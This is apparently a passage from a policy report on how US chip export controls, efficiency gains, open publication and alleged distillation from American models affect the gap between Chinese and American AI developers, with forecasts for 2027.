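These results do not show that the limits had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the model mainly shows how much a good developer could do with the chips the first rule allowed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. By his estimate, the cost of a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and V3 came close to American models that were seven to 10 months older.

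Efficiency helps a follower catch up only while the leader does not use the same methods. In the delay formula, a method that triples efficiency shortens a Chinese developer's delay by about five months if nobody else uses it. Once American developers adopt it, that gain disappears. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American developers could adopt them quickly and apply them to far more chips. Chinese developers were also not always more efficient. In a 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their training methods were weaker and they used data less efficiently.

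Open publication probably helps Chinese developers more by sparing them from repeating each other's experiments. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces computation on long texts by having the model look back only at selected earlier tokens. Companies with few chips can therefore benefit from each other's research without sharing chips. American developers can read the same papers but publish much less in return.

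Kimi K3's performance owes less to efficiency. Axios reported that the model cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, but in Artificial Analysis's test of office work, it cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. The likely explanation is that Moonshot charges less per token but K3 generates many more tokens. Moonshot therefore seems to have achieved some of K3's performance by using more computation for each task, which makes the model harder to offer to many users when chips are scarce.

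### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a competitor's model by distillation, which means training on that model's answers. Companies commonly use distillation to train smaller, cheaper models from their own large ones. Leading American developers forbid customers from using it to build competing models, and Chinese companies have to get around regional bans to use some of these developers' services.

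In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that by September US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but also cites analysts who see other reasons for China's progress. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

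China's Foreign Ministry has called such accusations groundless. DeepSeek told reviewers of its Nature paper that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data might contain some. Its answer concerned V3 and R1, so it does not address Anthropic's later accusation.

If each of the 16 million exchanges in the alleged copying had 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion, about half a percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the main part of training, which gives a model most of its knowledge, but it can be very effective at a later stage, when a model learns to reason or use tools. DeepSeek showed this in 2025 by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's answers to reasoning problems. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

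Distillation could therefore save a developer much of the computing power and expert work needed to discover good solutions, but the developer would still need chips for the main training run and to serve users. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so it helps a developer stay within a few months of the leading models more than it helps the developer overtake them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse at hacking than at other tasks. American developers restrict help with hacking, so a model that learned from their models' answers would have seen few good examples. Two other results do not fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than overall, and a DeepSeek model came second on Artificial Analysis's hacking index in October, as 박 reports. Moonshot may instead have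 trained K3 less on such tasks.

The committee's claim of "much" is therefore hard to confirm. If Anthropic's records are accurate, the accounts and exchanges it described are strong evidence of large-scale distillation. To measure how much the models gained, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the Chinese developers have the data to do this.

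### Why the effect of the limits is hard to isolate

Several researchers have estimated how much computing power the limits take away from China, but none appears to have measured how many months the limits have delayed its developers. RAND says that controls have "substantially slowed China's progress", but it infers this from how AI development works and does not compare China's actual progress with what it would have achieved without the controls.

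The effect of the limits is hard to judge partly because it is delayed. A company may need a year or more to install chips, run experiments and train a model, so a model released today reflects the rules of one or two years ago. Those rules changed often, and Chinese companies delayed the effect of each new limit by stockpiling H800s, H20s and foreign memory while they could still buy them.

The observed gap also reflects limits that are only partly enforced. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's computing power. For example, if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the banned servers described in the disputed financing documents, the model is evidence that Moonshot got around the limits. If Moonshot used only legal chips, K3 is better evidence that a developer can do well despite the limits.

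American companies would have more computing power even without the limits, because they have more money. Kyle Chan, a researcher on China's technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that both export controls and limited capital hold back Chinese developers. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Alibaba could buy chips as freely as Microsoft, it would still buy less than a quarter as many a year. With g at 12, the delay formula gives a delay of about seven months from a difference of that size alone, equal to the observed average.

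But Chinese companies spend less partly because of the limits. Tencent had money for chips it could not get. Chinese companies had ordered two million H200s, which at about $27,000 each would have cost $54 billion, roughly Alibaba's entire three-year budget. Investors may also be reluctant to finance a developer that cannot get good hardware. Researchers therefore cannot easily separate the effect of money from the effect of chip supply.

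In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang notes that researchers from China move to the United States for higher salaries and access to more chips. If the limits encourage some researchers to leave China, they help American developers as well as hindering Chinese ones, and an estimate based only on chips would leave out this effect.

Comparisons with other developers suggest that computing power explains only part of the ranking. Google probably has more computing power than any other company, yet its Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the new Artificial Analysis index, eight points behind the leader and only four ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but its open-weight models score below Kimi's. Chinese developers do better than those in every country except the United States, although few of the others face comparable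 limits.

American developers' own setbacks also affect the gap. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. A Chinese developer that gained on OpenAI during those delays would have done so regardless of US chip policy.

### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasters disagree about whether Chinese models will trail American ones or overtake them. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened export controls and American developers cracked down on distillation. That would be a modest change from the average gap since 2023. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese developer will overtake the American ones on a major public leaderboard.

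Anthropic describes two possible worlds in 2028, which differ mainly in whether China keeps its access to American computing power. In one, democracies have a secure lead, and in the other, China is close behind or ahead. Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Chinese ones, uses these scenarios to argue for stricter limits and does not estimate how likely either is.

Parrack's estimates imply a much larger change than Ahmed expects. Parrack suggests that as AI models do more of the research themselves, 3.5 times as much computing power might make research about 1.9 times as fast. In a year, an American developer would then make 12 months of progress while a Chinese one made a little over six. A gap of seven months at the end of 2026 would grow to nearly 13 by the end of 2027. This assumes that Chinese developers cannot copy American results and that American developers go at full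 speed, which Parrack argues they should not do.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that pressure from the chip limits will build later. It judged that China had enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 processors and might keep up as American clusters grew to several hundred thousand. If the trend continues, training a single frontier model would require millions of processors by 2030. On this view, China could remain close in 2027 and then fall behind because it cannot gather enough chips for a single training run.

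The November 2026 rule will probably have little effect on models released in early 2027, because developers will have trained many of them before the February licensing deadline for existing rentals. If BIS refuses many licenses, the rule should start to affect training in the second half of that year.

Private tests will be the most useful evidence. A gap of about a year at the end of 2027 would support the view that the limits have become a serious obstacle, especially if Chinese developers had also fallen further behind in computing power. A gap of less than four months, after a year of strict enforcement, would be strong evidence against that view. First place on a public leaderboard would be less informative, since Kimi K3 has already beaten the best American models in one of Arena's categories despite being far behind them at hacking.

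Comparing Chinese companies with each other could help separate the causes. Alibaba and ByteDance train models on chips they rent abroad, so the November rule should affect them most. Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025 and relies more on Chinese chips. If Alibaba and ByteDance lose ground to Zhipu after February, the new rule is the likely reason. If all three fall behind American developers at the same rate, the crackdown on distillation or faster American research would be a better explanation. If BIS approves most of the rentals and the gap still widens, the November rule cannot be the main cause.
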